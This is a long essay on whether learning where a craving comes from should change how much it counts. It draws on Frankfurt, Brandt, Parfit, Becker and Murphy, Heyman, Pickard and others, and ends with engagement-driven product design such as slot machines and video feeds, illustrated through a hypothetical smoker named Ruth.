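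On Watson's account, learning where a desire came from plays a modest role. He distinguishes values from other desires by why the person has them, since she can want the same thing for several reasons. Someone may feel a strong aversion to divorce that comes entirely from her upbringing, even though she sees no reason to stay in her marriage. If she finds out where the aversion came from, she may stop mistaking it for a judgement.

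But Watson also argues that some activities, such as eating and sex, may be worthwhile only because people have an appetite for them. Most people would think they had lost something if they never felt hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. He even mentions tobacco after a fine meal, which makes no sense to anyone who has never craved it. So on his account, Ruth could value the after-dinner cigarette even though the drug itself produced her appetite for it.

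*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the stages of Frankfurt's reply to Watson. Frankfurt conceded that his remark about resounding commitment was "terribly obscure" and compared endorsing a desire to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever, but if she has good reason to expect the same result each time, she can stop without being arbitrary. Similarly, someone who finds no conflict among her attitudes, and expects to find none, can stop asking whether she really endorses a desire. Where desires do conflict, Frankfurt says that she makes up her mind, and the rejected desire becomes an "outlaw". She may still feel it, but she gives it no place among her priorities.

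Richard Holton (2009), in lecture notes titled *Identification*, doubts that the comparison with arithmetic applies to desires. Someone who stops checking a sum decides that no more checking is needed, whereas someone who rejects a desire takes sides. Nothing ensures that a person takes sides consistently. She might prefer being moved by desire A to being moved by desire B, B to C, and C to A.

Frankfurt later replaced decision with satisfaction, meaning that a person has no tendency to change how things stand with her. Being satisfied requires no further attitude, so there is no new desire for Watson to ask about. In lectures from 2004, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) calls such a person wholehearted and denies that a desire gives anyone even a weak reason to satisfy it. Instead, it gives her the problem of whether to accept it or push it away.

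"What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves", he writes, not how we got here. He thinks a wholehearted will would be no less free if causes beyond the person's control, or even blind chance, had produced it. He also argues that children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love does not come from noticing that the children are unusually valuable. This counts against the view that a desire is suspect unless its object's merits produced it, since that view would make much parental love suspect.

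This is a strong argument against a general suspicion of causes but a less persuasive defence of satisfaction. Peeters, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, points out that depression or boredom can also leave someone with no inclination to change. After six evening shifts in a row, Ruth may be too tired to mind anything, including the videos. Frankfurt accepts some of this, since he says that people may consent to their desires in "weary resignation", and Holton's notes stress that identification means acceptance and does not require approval. Endorsement is more demanding. If an unwilling user reads that expert designers built the feed, concludes that she can't beat them and stops trying, she has accepted the craving in Frankfurt's later sense without coming to approve of it.

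Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the problem arises because Frankfurt's analysis rests on the attitudes the person happens to have. Watson illustrates the point with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens may want exactly what they want to want, because their rulers conditioned them that way. He admits that the example counts against his own account as well as Frankfurt's.

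One way to deal with such cases is to ask what the person would endorse if she knew more. In a footnote to the lectures, Frankfurt declines to discuss whether he should say that what matters is what we would care about if we were properly acquainted with it, but he remarks that his account could easily accommodate the change.

### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt had already built a theory around informed desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Desires are not true or false, so it is unclear how anyone could criticise one as irrational. Brandt proposed testing a desire by seeing what happens to it when the person faces the facts. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, sets out the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible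 and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or an artificially induced state such as relaxation. A smoker could hear a lecture on lung disease as she opens a packet of cigarettes, but she could not be shown a poster that called smokers fools.

A desire is irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. Brandt applies the test to desires for things people want for their own sake, since facts can obviously change what someone wants only as a means.

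Suppose a man has hated fish soup since childhood, when he ate it on a ferry and was sick. He now reminds himself at each meal that the waves made him sick and that he has eaten fish happily ever since. If the aversion fades, Brandt counts it as irrational. He can treat information about the aversion's origin as relevant because, on his definition, a fact is relevant if having it in mind would change how attractive the thing seems to the person. Adrian Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that the test consists essentially in undoing odd associations like this one, which people pick up as children. In her view, it distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

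Addiction is a problem for Brandt's view. Suppose that for six weeks, whenever Ruth reaches for her cigarettes, she thinks about her lungs, her savings, and the fact that nicotine strengthened her craving and that much of the calm she gets is relief from withdrawal. A colleague who smokes only at parties does the same, and by the end he no longer wants a cigarette. Ruth has the same beliefs he does. But if her craving is sensitized, it doesn't depend on her beliefs about what is good, so it is likely to be about as strong as when she began. By Brandt's definitions, her colleague's mild liking was then irrational because it faded, and her craving is rational because it survived. This means that the more firmly a drug has taken hold, the more easily the desire for it passes Brandt's test.

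Brandt accepted that some desires learned firmly at an early age might resist extinction by any means, and that by his definitions they "qualify as rational". Sennett argues that, by Brandt's test, an alcoholic's desire to drink is not irrational even if he has lost his family, job and friends to drink and still cannot stop. Replying that the man can't really have grasped the facts would, without independent evidence, assume what Brandt needs to show.

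Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. Desires that facts would create or strengthen are rational, those that facts would extinguish are irrational, and those that facts would not affect are non-rational. Ruth's craving would then be non-rational, which seems a better description of a pull that doesn't respond to evidence either way.

In Brandt's defence, when he calls a desire rational he means only that it isn't irrational to have, and he denies that lacking it would be irrational. Ruth's wish to live to sixty also survives full information, and she may reasonably decide to act on that wish. But if she decides by weighing her surviving desires by their strength, the craving counts at its full strength, most of which may come from sensitization.

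### Railton's and Lewis's repairs

Peter Railton changed the question in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. This can differ from what the informed version wants for herself. An informed Ruth has no wish to read a leaflet on quitting, because she knows everything in it, but she may want the actual Ruth to read it.

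Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, although Lonnie may not want clear liquids.

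Ruth-Plus may remember the craving very well, and may even still feel it. That no longer matters much, because the question is now what she wants Ruth to want, and someone who feels a craving can easily wish that another person didn't. She will probably want Ruth to want something else. Her advice will also fit Ruth's circumstances. If Ruth is halfway through a bad shift, with no nicotine patches and a steam press to operate, Ruth-Plus might want her to smoke now and see a doctor in the morning.

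David Lewis made a different change in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. Desire alone isn't enough, because a thoughtful addict may desire his euphoric daze without valuing it at all, and hate himself for desiring it. For Lewis, something is a value if people like us would be disposed to value it once we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether it is, a person would imagine as completely as she can what life with it would be like, then notice whether she wants to want it.

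Lewis in effect tests the second-order desire against the facts, whereas Brandt tested the craving itself, and this avoids the difficulty about addiction. If a sensitized craving doesn't respond to what the person believes, no amount of information will test it properly. But the theory of sensitization doesn't imply that her attitude to the craving is equally unresponsive. Ruth can learn something and come to disapprove of her craving, even though she still feels it as strongly as before.

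Lewis's second-order desires differ slightly from Frankfurt's. Frankfurt asks whether a person wants a desire to move her to act, while Lewis asks whether she desires to have the desire at all. Greenspan recalls that she objected to wanting cigarettes only so far as it led her to smoke them. She clearly did not want the desire to move her to act, but she may have been indifferent to having it. The difference is small for an ordinary smoker, but it can matter to someone who is trying to drink less and still hopes to keep enjoying wine.

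Both repairs depend on an informed self whose judgement the craving has not affected. Watson noticed that some desires change a person's evaluations for as long as she has them, so that she sincerely thinks the object worthwhile while she feels the pull but not an hour later. An adviser with the craving would give poor advice, however much she knew. Acquiring full information might also cause a craving. To know exactly what heroin is like, Ruth-Plus might have to take it, and she might then want more. Lewis asks for imagination and not experience, which helps a little, but imagining a drug vividly enough can also set off craving in someone who has used it.

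### Parfit's drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised an example that removes nearly everything people normally dislike about addiction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful, but it will become very painful if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. He will always give you as much of the drug as you need. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

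Few people would accept. But suppose that how well a life goes depends on the total of satisfied desires, each counted by its strength, less the total of unsatisfied ones. Give the morning desire a strength of 8. You would also have a standing wish to be free of the drug, and as life is otherwise normal this wish is fairly weak, say 3. Count both once a day for forty years, which is 14,600 days:

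14,600 × 8 − 14,600 × 3 = 116,800 − 43,800 = 73,000

On this view, Parfit benefits you greatly by addicting you to the drug and then supplying it, and the total stays positive as long as the morning desire is stronger than the regret.

He calls theories that count in this way summative, and contrasts them with global theories, which consider only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about some large part of it. On a global theory, the life without the drug is better for you because you prefer it, even if the drug would bring you thousands of satisfied cravings. The two kinds of theory also give different answers when someone can have either fifty years of superb life or an endless life that is only just worth living. The sum of satisfied desires would eventually be larger in the endless life, but a person could reasonably prefer the fifty years.

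The example matters for Brandt because a global theory never adds the morning desire to the total, so it makes no difference whether that desire would survive the facts. The theory also doesn't need to explain how the desire arose. The victim knows that Parfit caused it, but she would have the same reason to prefer a life without it if she had woken up with it one day for no reason. On this theory, Ruth's informed preference about smoking is her preference, knowing the facts, between spending the next thirty years as a smoker and spending them as a non-smoker. Her longing at a quarter past nine each evening is part of one of those lives, so she must consider how it would feel to live with it or be rid of it, but the theory doesn't count it separately each time it occurs.

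But an improved drug could also make you glad, on reflection and with full knowledge, to be an addict. Before the injection you prefer the life without it, and afterwards you and all your later selves prefer the life with it. Anyone who relies on global preferences must say which preference counts. A rule that favors the one you had before the injection would also condemn good changes, as when people who never wanted children have them and are then wholeheartedly glad. Appealing to the informed self doesn't easily solve the problem, since someone must first decide whether she is informed before the injection or after it. Notes on Frankfurt's essay from Pomona College raise the underlying question of whether it matters how a person's desires and her second-order desires came to agree. Frankfurt says it doesn't. His view is hardest to accept here, because most people hesitate over the improved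 drug.

### When is a withdrawn endorsement well informed?

On the second view, learning where a craving comes from matters only through its effect on whether the person endorses it. Nicotine's effect on Ruth's brain, or a company's tuning of a feed, does not by itself discredit a craving. If two smokers read the same article and one disowns her craving while the other thinks it over and still endorses hers, both may be right about themselves. Experiments are needed to find out how often people change their minds after reading about a product's design.

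But people can withdraw an endorsement for bad reasons as easily as they can give one, so a view that relies on informed endorsement needs to explain how good reasons differ from bad ones. Watson describes a man who disowns his sexual desires because he thinks they are the work of the devil. His endorsement changes completely because of a false belief about where the desires come from. Watson compares him with a celibate who gives up sex for something better. Unlike the first man, the celibate believes he is giving up something good.

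True information can mislead in a similar way if it applies too broadly. Ruth might read that her craving is "just brain chemistry" and feel that it can't really be hers. But her love of music and her affection for her sister depend on her brain too. An explanation that would discredit everything she cares about gives her no particular reason to disown the craving. A better reason would be specific to this desire, for instance that it has grown while her enjoyment has not, which she can check against her own experience.

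When a person judges a craving also matters. Greenspan found that when she was struggling to write, she played down the reasons against smoking, including how hard it would be to stop again once the paper was done. Cosmos Institute suggests that phones seldom overpower people's judgement, but that people often scroll before they reflect. This is a reason to distrust the approval Ruth gives in bed at five to midnight, and to wait before trusting the disgust she feels straight after reading an angry article about the video app. Watson would exclude both reactions, because he relies on what a person judges in a cool moment.

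A person can also push away too much. Velleman, whose argument Peeters reports, discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the effort to disown the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a feeling from the person who has it, whereas someone who rejects a desire can remain fully aware of it. His reply is fair, but the Rat Man's case still gives Ruth some reason to be careful about the companion. If she learned that its makers had tuned it to keep her talking, she might dismiss the whole craving as their doing, including a wish for company that she had long before she opened the app.

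Greenspan's way of seeing her own habit avoids these mistakes. She thought it might be best to regard the impulse to smoke as external, the product of a habit she had acquired and could therefore shed without becoming a fundamentally different person. Her belief about the impulse's origin was true and useful for thinking about quitting, and she could hold it without pretending that she had never enjoyed a cigarette.

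## Third view: a craving is an ordinary preference

Greenspan found it useful to regard her impulse to smoke as external. The third view makes no distinction between internal and external wants. Ruth's wish for a cigarette is one of her preferences, like her wish for a hot meal or a day off, and its weight depends on how much she will give up to satisfy it, not on how she came to have it.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave this view its most exact form, and they think addicts usually plan well. The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks addicts often choose badly, and Hanna Pickard thinks some cravings make no sense even to the people who have them. Neither Heyman nor Pickard fully holds the third view, but both provide much of the evidence that addicts do choose.

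### A stock of past smoking

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that a person's wellbeing at any moment depends on three things:

u = u(y, c, S)

Here c is how much she smokes now, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock that her past smoking has built up. Each new cigarette adds to the stock, and a fixed share of it, δ, fades in each period:

change in S = c − δ × S

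Suppose Ruth smokes fifteen cigarettes a day and the stock fades by 10 per cent a day. It settles at 150, where the fifteen she adds each day replace the fifteen that fade. If she stops, it falls to about 72 after a week.

The stock makes her worse off by harming her health and making the same cigarette less satisfying. It also raises the value of smoking the next cigarette compared with going without. So she can enjoy smoking less and want it more while her underlying tastes, the function u, stay the same. Becker and Murphy's account is therefore compatible with much of what Robinson and Berridge describe, but it treats the stronger want as a preference like any other.

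They call someone potentially addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more later, which happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, a is how much the stock raises the value of the next cigarette, and b is how steeply the harm mounts as the stock grows. Take two smokers with a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The patient one has σ = 0.05, so the left side is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, and her past smoking leads her to cut down. The impatient one has σ = 0.3, so it is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and her habit feeds itself.

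When this effect is strong, consumption climbs towards a high level if the stock is above a threshold and falls to nothing if it is below. This would explain why strong addictions tend to end abruptly. It would also explain how a few terrible months can leave a lasting habit, since stress can push the stock over the threshold and the stock is still there when the stress ends.

The model also implies that a smoker who expects the price to rise next year should cut down now. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this on yearly cigarette sales in the American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. They estimated that the same rise lasting only one period cuts consumption by about 0.7 per cent in the period before,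 3 per cent in that period and 1.5 per cent in the next. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which used interviews with American adults, also found that smokers look ahead.

The drop before the price rise is the most informative figure, because smokers who ignored the future would not have cut down early. But it doesn't show that smokers are content with their plans. Someone who expects to give in to every future craving, and dreads the cost, would also cut down early.

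Becker and Murphy answer the complaint that real addicts are miserable by arguing that people often become addicted because something, such as a divorce or a death, has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare a smoker who says she wants to stop but cannot to a single person who wants to marry but hasn't managed it. On their view, the smoker will stop when she finds a way that makes the long-term gain sufficiently larger than the short-term loss.

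In this model, Ruth already knows that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving, and has allowed for it. A smoker who didn't know this could benefit from learning where her craving came from, because the same process will go on producing later ones. But she would be learning about the consequences of smoking, and the craving she already has would still count in full. Becker and Murphy have good evidence that such information reduces smoking, since cigarette consumption per person was down by an estimated 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health.

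### Do addicts value anything more?

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reach a similar position without mathematics in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010). A philosophers' discussion thread, University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*, lists their three claims: addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites; we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them; and we do not know whether she acts autonomously when she takes the drug.

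The obvious evidence against this view is that many addicts say they use drugs against their will. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, who criticise the liberal account in *Pleasure and Addiction*, describe how Foddy and Savulescu explain these reports. In their explanation, most people think addicts are helpless, so an addict who admits to using drugs because she likes them gives the least acceptable answer. Claiming compulsion deflects blame, and she may come to believe it herself.

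Other evidence suggests that many addicts don't feel at odds with their drug use. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) cites an American estimate that 21.1 million people needed treatment for substance use in 2006 and were not getting it. Only 4.5 per cent of them thought they needed it. Some of the rest may have given up hope, as other philosophers have suggested, but it would be odd if all of them had.

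Foddy and Savulescu are right that stigma distorts what people say, but it doesn't always distort in the same direction. Ruth might tell a nurse that she longs to quit and tell her workmates that she loves smoking, suiting her answer to her audience. If we can't tell what she values most, we can't conclude that it is cigarettes. Yet Foddy and Savulescu come close to that conclusion. According to Henden, they assume by default that most addicts act on their "considered, most valued priority".

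In the discussion thread, Stephen Kershnar raises a different objection. He imagines a Spartan who wants heroin as badly as any addict but is so disciplined that he never takes it. If Kershnar is right that the Spartan isn't addicted, a strong appetite is not enough for addiction, and it also matters how well the person controls whether they act on it.

### Rats, vouchers and recovery

Experimenters once gave rats unlimited cocaine in otherwise bare cages, and within three weeks 90 per cent of them were dead. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, argues that the deaths reflect how little else the cages offered. When Serge Ahmed gave rats a second lever that delivered sweet water, 90 per cent chose it over the drug, even when the dose was high, when the water required many more presses, and when they had a long history of escalating drug use. Marco Venniro and colleagues later found that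 almost every rat preferred the company of another rat to the drug. The experimenters could reverse these choices by punishing the rat for choosing company or by making it wait for it. Delaying both rewards also moved rats from sweet water towards the drug, probably because an injected drug takes longer to reward a rat than sugar does. Rats may therefore prefer sweet water partly because they are impatient.

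The closest human equivalent is contingency management, in which a clinic rewards people for abstaining. *Addictive actions* (Henden, 2013) summarises Heyman's description of a programme in which cocaine users earned vouchers for each clean urine test and could exchange them for modest things such as cinema passes and sports equipment. The vouchers' value rose with each week of abstinence and dropped back to the lowest level after a positive test. In one early experiment, about 70 per cent of these users stayed abstinent for the first five weeks, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those who received ordinary counselling. Another comparison group, which received vouchers whether or not its members abstained, did worse than those who had to earn them. In a later study, the share who were drug-free rose from 60 to almost 80 per cent in the year after the vouchers stopped.

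These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that cravings are irresistible. They are also a problem for the third view, because people who had really judged cocaine to be worth their jobs and savings should not trade it for a cinema pass, which is worth very little. Pickard suggests that small rewards work by prompting people to stop and deliberate, which gives long-term considerations more weight. If so, many of the users already had good reasons, by their own standards, to abstain, and the voucher led them to act on those reasons.

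Recovery rates support the same conclusion. In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) analysed a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Interviewers asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug when their dependence began and whether it had ended. He found that roughly the same proportion of people who were still addicted quit each year, however long they had been addicted. The yearly chances of quitting in the table are calculated from the half-lives he reports.

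| Drug | Time for half to recover | Implied chance of recovering each year | Still dependent late on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | About 5%, well into their 40s |
| Marijuana | 6 years | 11% | About 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | More than 15%, well into their 60s |

Only 16 per cent of those currently dependent were in treatment, so most people must recover without it. They tend to give ordinary reasons for quitting, such as money, trouble with the law, or wanting to make their parents proud. The yearly chance of quitting doesn't fall as the addiction goes on, though it should if drugs changed the brain in ways that made quitting steadily harder.

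Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, reply that many of these recoveries may not be recoveries from addiction. They cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who had been dependent by the first interview should have been counted as dependent again at the second. Among patients recruited from treatment units, 90 to 95 per cent received the same diagnosis both times, but in a community sample only about 30 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men did. Heilig and colleagues also object that the analysis leaves out opioids, and that nearly 10 per cent of those diagnosed with alcohol dependence never recovered during the survey. Because 12.5 per cent of Americans had been dependent on alcohol at some time, those who never recovered make up more than 1 per cent of the population.

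Both sides can be right about different people. Doctors mostly see severe cases, and *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* cites relapse rates of 40 to 60 per cent among treated patients, whereas surveys include many people whose problem was mild. The figures still rule out the idea that people usually fail to overcome a craving that has a cause in the brain.

Heyman writes that addiction "is not compulsive drug use, but it also is not rational drug use". People tend to compare options one choice at a time, and choosing the better option each time can leave them worse off overall. Suppose an evening of videos is worth 12 − 0.8n to Ruth and an evening with a book is worth 10 − 0.8n, where n is how many of the last ten evenings she spent on videos. The more she watches, the more tired and restless she gets, which spoils both. The videos are worth 2 more on any given evening. But if she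 always chooses them, n rises to 10 and each evening is worth 4, whereas always choosing the book would make each evening worth 10. Her choices are accurate evidence of what she prefers tonight, but weak evidence of which set of evenings she would rather have.

### Hunger, love and ambition have causes too

The third view's main objection to origin information is that, as Heyman puts it, "all behavior has a biological basis". Ruth's love of music has a cause in the brain, as do hunger and ambition, so such a cause cannot discredit a craving by itself. A genetic cause cannot either. Identical twins are more alike in their religious and political beliefs than fraternal twins, even when they grew up apart, and few people would disown a belief because genes influenced it.

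The objection also applies to the effects of repetition. Becker and Murphy apply their model of addiction to music, religion, work and other people, since a person who has spent years on any of these may want more of it as a result. So learning that past use built a craving doesn't distinguish it from other preferences either.

Brain scans give some support to the idea that cravings are ordinary. Pickard reports work by Leonie Koban and colleagues, who identified a pattern of brain activity that predicts how strongly people say they crave drugs or food. The pattern's response to drug cues in heavy smokers and in people with alcohol or cocaine problems was indistinguishable from its response to food cues in healthy people. The groups differed in which cues set it off. This counts against a special kind of addictive desire, but not against Robinson and Berridge's view that drugs over-stimulate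 the same system that makes people want food.

The objection does not refute the first view, because that view depends on a specific fault, in which a person has come to want something more than they enjoy it. Its supporters still have to show that the person in question has this fault.

Explaining a craving by its causes can also hide a person's own reasons from her. People take drugs to relieve pain, boredom or loneliness, to stay awake, and to feel close to others. Pickard cites a study of people who used both cocaine and heroin, which linked cocaine use to good moods and good news, and heroin use to sadness and anger. A theory based on dopamine alone would not predict that pattern. Some people are also attached to a drug as if it were an old friend. Homeless heroin users told two ethnographers that heroin was their "old lady" and that they had been faithful to her for over twenty years.

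When a craving serves a purpose, Pickard advises finding out what the drug does for the person and looking for something else that does it. Ruth smokes for the company at the loading door as well as for the nicotine. If she comes to think her altered brain explains every cigarette, she has less reason to notice that she smokes more on lonely shifts, and she may buy patches when what she needs is somewhere to sit with her friends.

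Learning the cause of a feeling can even create a desire. Some patients leave hospital physically dependent on opioid painkillers without knowing it. When withdrawal starts, they think they have flu, and they don't crave opioids. If someone explains that they are in withdrawal and that an opioid would relieve it, they typically want one. Pickard would not call this a craving in the ordinary sense until they have felt the relief, but it is a new desire produced by true information about their bodies.

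She makes an exception for cravings that cues trigger in someone who expects nothing from the drug. The explanation for these cravings is in the brain, not in the person's reasons, and it can help make sense of an experience that baffles them.

### Which of her choices count?

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel build that exception into a model. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), they describe a person who is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode she weighs everything, including the chance that she will lose control later. In the "hot" mode, which cues can trigger, she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. Past use and time spent around cues make the switch more likely. She can manage the risk beforehand by avoiding cues or entering rehabilitation. Bernheim and Rangel judge how well off she is only by her cold choices, and treat many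 of her hot ones as mistakes.

Suppose Ruth smokes six cigarettes a day in the cold mode and nine in the hot mode. When the price doubles, she halves the six but still smokes the nine, so her total falls from fifteen to twelve. An economist who looked only at the total would see an ordinary customer who responds mildly to the price, when she wanted far fewer cigarettes than she bought. Her cold self can also look ahead, so she might cut down before an announced price rise, as Becker and Murphy predict. We therefore can't tell from sales figures alone whether every cigarette reflects a preference.

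This is a better argument for giving people information about a craving's origin than a general story about the brain, because it concerns how a particular choice came about. Deliberate choices also have causes in the brain, but no cue has cut the deliberation short.

Taken literally, though, the hot mode is too strong. Pickard imagines someone with an alcohol problem who badly craves a glass of vodka and is about to drink it when the bartender tells him it is poison. He won't drink it unless he wants to die, though he might if there were only a small chance of poison. So even during a strong craving, a person responds to what he believes about the drink. In a more realistic version of the model, cues would distort how a person weighs his options without stopping him from weighing them.

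One experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, measured such a distortion in money. People taking buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat heroin addiction, made real choices between cash and an extra dose that they would receive five days later. Those who had just had their regular dose valued the extra one at a median of $35, while those who were still waiting for their regular dose, and craving, valued the extra one at $60. The wait for the extra dose was five days either way, so a consistent planner of Becker and Murphy's kind should have valued it equally whether or not they were craving.

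Bernheim and Rangel might take the $35 as the more accurate figure. But by the time the extra dose arrived, the next regular one would be overdue, so the patients would probably be craving again. Those who had just had a dose may have underestimated how much they would want it, much as people who shop after a big meal buy too little food. People don't always judge their own wants better when they are calm, so someone has to decide when they do.

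### Compulsion without irresistible desire

In a 2013 paper, Henden defends the idea of compulsion while accepting that addicts can refrain. On his account, a compulsive action belongs to a habit that the person would continue even if she had no desire to and judged it better to stop, and despite an effort that would be enough for a normal person with equally strong urges. She can still stop, but it takes more effort than others need, and she may misjudge how much. After several failures, she may also expect to fail and try less hard without noticing. This explains why vouchers can help people who have already failed to quit by themselves. Henden adds that we blame a heroin addict less than a first-time user who also injects against her better judgement, because we assume the addict finds it harder to refrain.

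The weak point is the idea that she would go on without any desire for the drug. That idea relies on Robinson and Berridge's evidence that "wanting" can occur without "liking". Pickard would say that a smoker who is drawn to a cigarette she won't enjoy still desires it.

Ten years later, Henden conceded much more to Foddy and Savulescu. He agrees that many severely addicted people take drugs because they truly want to, but denies that this makes their choice fully autonomous, because autonomy also depends on how they came to value the drug. In his account, a person starts using the drug to manage bad feelings. The feelings return worse when it wears off, so she uses more. Everything connected with the drug comes to matter more to her, and hobbies, friends and family less, until she can hardly imagine wanting another life.

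He describes an alcoholic he calls John, whose employer and doctor had both warned him what would happen if he kept drinking. John understood the warnings, but they seemed "dim, distant, blurry and of little significance", and he went home from rehabilitation and bought vodka. He stopped drinking only after he lost his job and, for a time, the use of his legs. After eleven years sober, he was surprised to find life much better without alcohol.

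This is the strongest reply to the third view because it applies even when the person fully endorses the desire, since the fault lies in the desire's history. But parenthood can crowd out old interests too, and new parents who neglect their hobbies and friends aren't usually thought less autonomous. Henden answers that drinking to escape feelings that drinking makes worse defeats its own purpose. That is a real difference, and Ruth can check for it by asking whether bad shifts have become easier or harder to bear since she started smoking to get through them. If they have become harder, she has learned something about the consequences of smoking, which Becker and Murphy could accept as a reason to stop. Henden admits that his case rests largely on conceptual argument and descriptions of experience, and that individuals will differ.

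### When she asks for help

The third view has trouble explaining Ruth's midnight limit. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with theories in which rival selves compete for control and one makes commitments to restrain the other. In their model, a person carries out a single consistent plan, so she has no need to lock herself out of anything. Ruth locked herself out in the spring, and on Wednesday she asked for the key. These choices conflict, and the rule that choices reveal preferences gives no way to tell which to believe. Foddy and Savulescu would point out that people who aren't addicted change their minds all the time, which is true, but most of them don't set a lock in advance to guard against it.

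A request for help to stop is easier for this view to accommodate, because it expresses a preference too. If Ruth asked for help, Becker and Murphy would assume that she wanted a less painful way to quit, and they expect people to try several methods before one works. Pickard would want to know what her cigarettes do for her. The causes of the craving then become useful even to people who deny that those causes discredit it, because a craving set off by a doorway needs a different remedy from one set off by a bad shift.

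## Fourth view: a product built for compulsive use discredits the craving it creates

The third view gave no way to tell which of Ruth's two decisions about the midnight limit to believe. The fourth view does, because the video app's makers helped create her wish to lift the limit but played no part in her decision to set it. On this view, a craving counts for less if it comes from a product that a company built for compulsive use. Its supporters need to explain how a company builds such a product, and why that matters for judging what Ruth wants as well as how much to blame the company.

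### How products keep people using them

The best-documented case is the slot machine. Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who studied gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas, describes it in her book *Addiction by Design*. Regular players told her they now played to stay in "the zone", where time and worries fell away, rather than to win. A win mattered mostly because it paid for more play.

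Several features help keep players at the machine. Payouts are unpredictable, and unpredictable rewards make cues more attractive to rats and probably to people. Play is also fast and continuous. Players managed about 300 games an hour with a lever and roughly twice that with buttons. Credits replaced coins, so players no longer had to stop to feed the machine. Both changes removed pauses in which a player might have left.

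Near-misses take more ingenuity. On an old mechanical reel with 22 stops, the jackpot symbol lands on the line once in 22 spins, and one of the two blanks beside it lands there twice in 22. In a modern machine, a chip draws a number and stops the reel at the position the makers have matched to it. Suppose there are 64 numbers, with one matched to the jackpot symbol and five to each neighbouring blank. The odds of landing the jackpot symbol fall to one in 64, but the game feels closer than on the old reel because the symbol stops just off the line in ten spins out of 64.

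Designers carried some of these methods into computer games and then into websites and apps. Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a handbook for product designers, arranges them in a loop of four steps. The first is a trigger, such as the buzz of Ruth's phone at twenty past eleven to tell her that someone she follows has posted a video. The second is an action, which should be as easy as possible, and here it is one tap. The third is a variable reward, since the clip may be very funny or quite dull. The fourth is an investment, such as following another account, which gives the app something to notify Ruth about tomorrow. Eyal expects that after enough rounds, boredom or loneliness will make her reach for the phone without the buzz.

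Other features make it harder to stop. A web page used to end, and the reader had to decide whether to load the next one. Infinite scroll removes that decision. Eyal notes that Pinterest, a site for collecting images, often shows pictures cut off at the bottom of the screen, so a user has to scroll to see the rest. Snapchat counts the consecutive days two friends have exchanged photographs. Missing a day resets the count and may annoy the friend, so teenagers can feel a lot of pressure to keep the streak going even when they have nothing to send.

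### Compulsion that nobody intended

Such a list may partly be a record of bad intentions, but a company can arrive at the same product without anyone wanting a compulsive user. Its engineers show two versions of the feed to two groups of people and keep the version with the longer sessions. They can do this thousands of times without knowing why one version held people longer.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine this possibility with a mathematical model. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. To rule out greed as the explanation, they assume that the company cares only about its users' welfare. Its only limitation is that it can see how long people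 stay but not how much they benefit.

The user in the model has two selves. Apply it to Ruth and her videos. If a clip appeals to her impulsive self, the next one starts before her reflective self has any say. This happens with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If the clip doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self chooses whether to go on. She gets an average value v from each clip while she is still interested, and after each clip she stays interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her. Every clip also costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, which at midnight is sleeping. The average results are:

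session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

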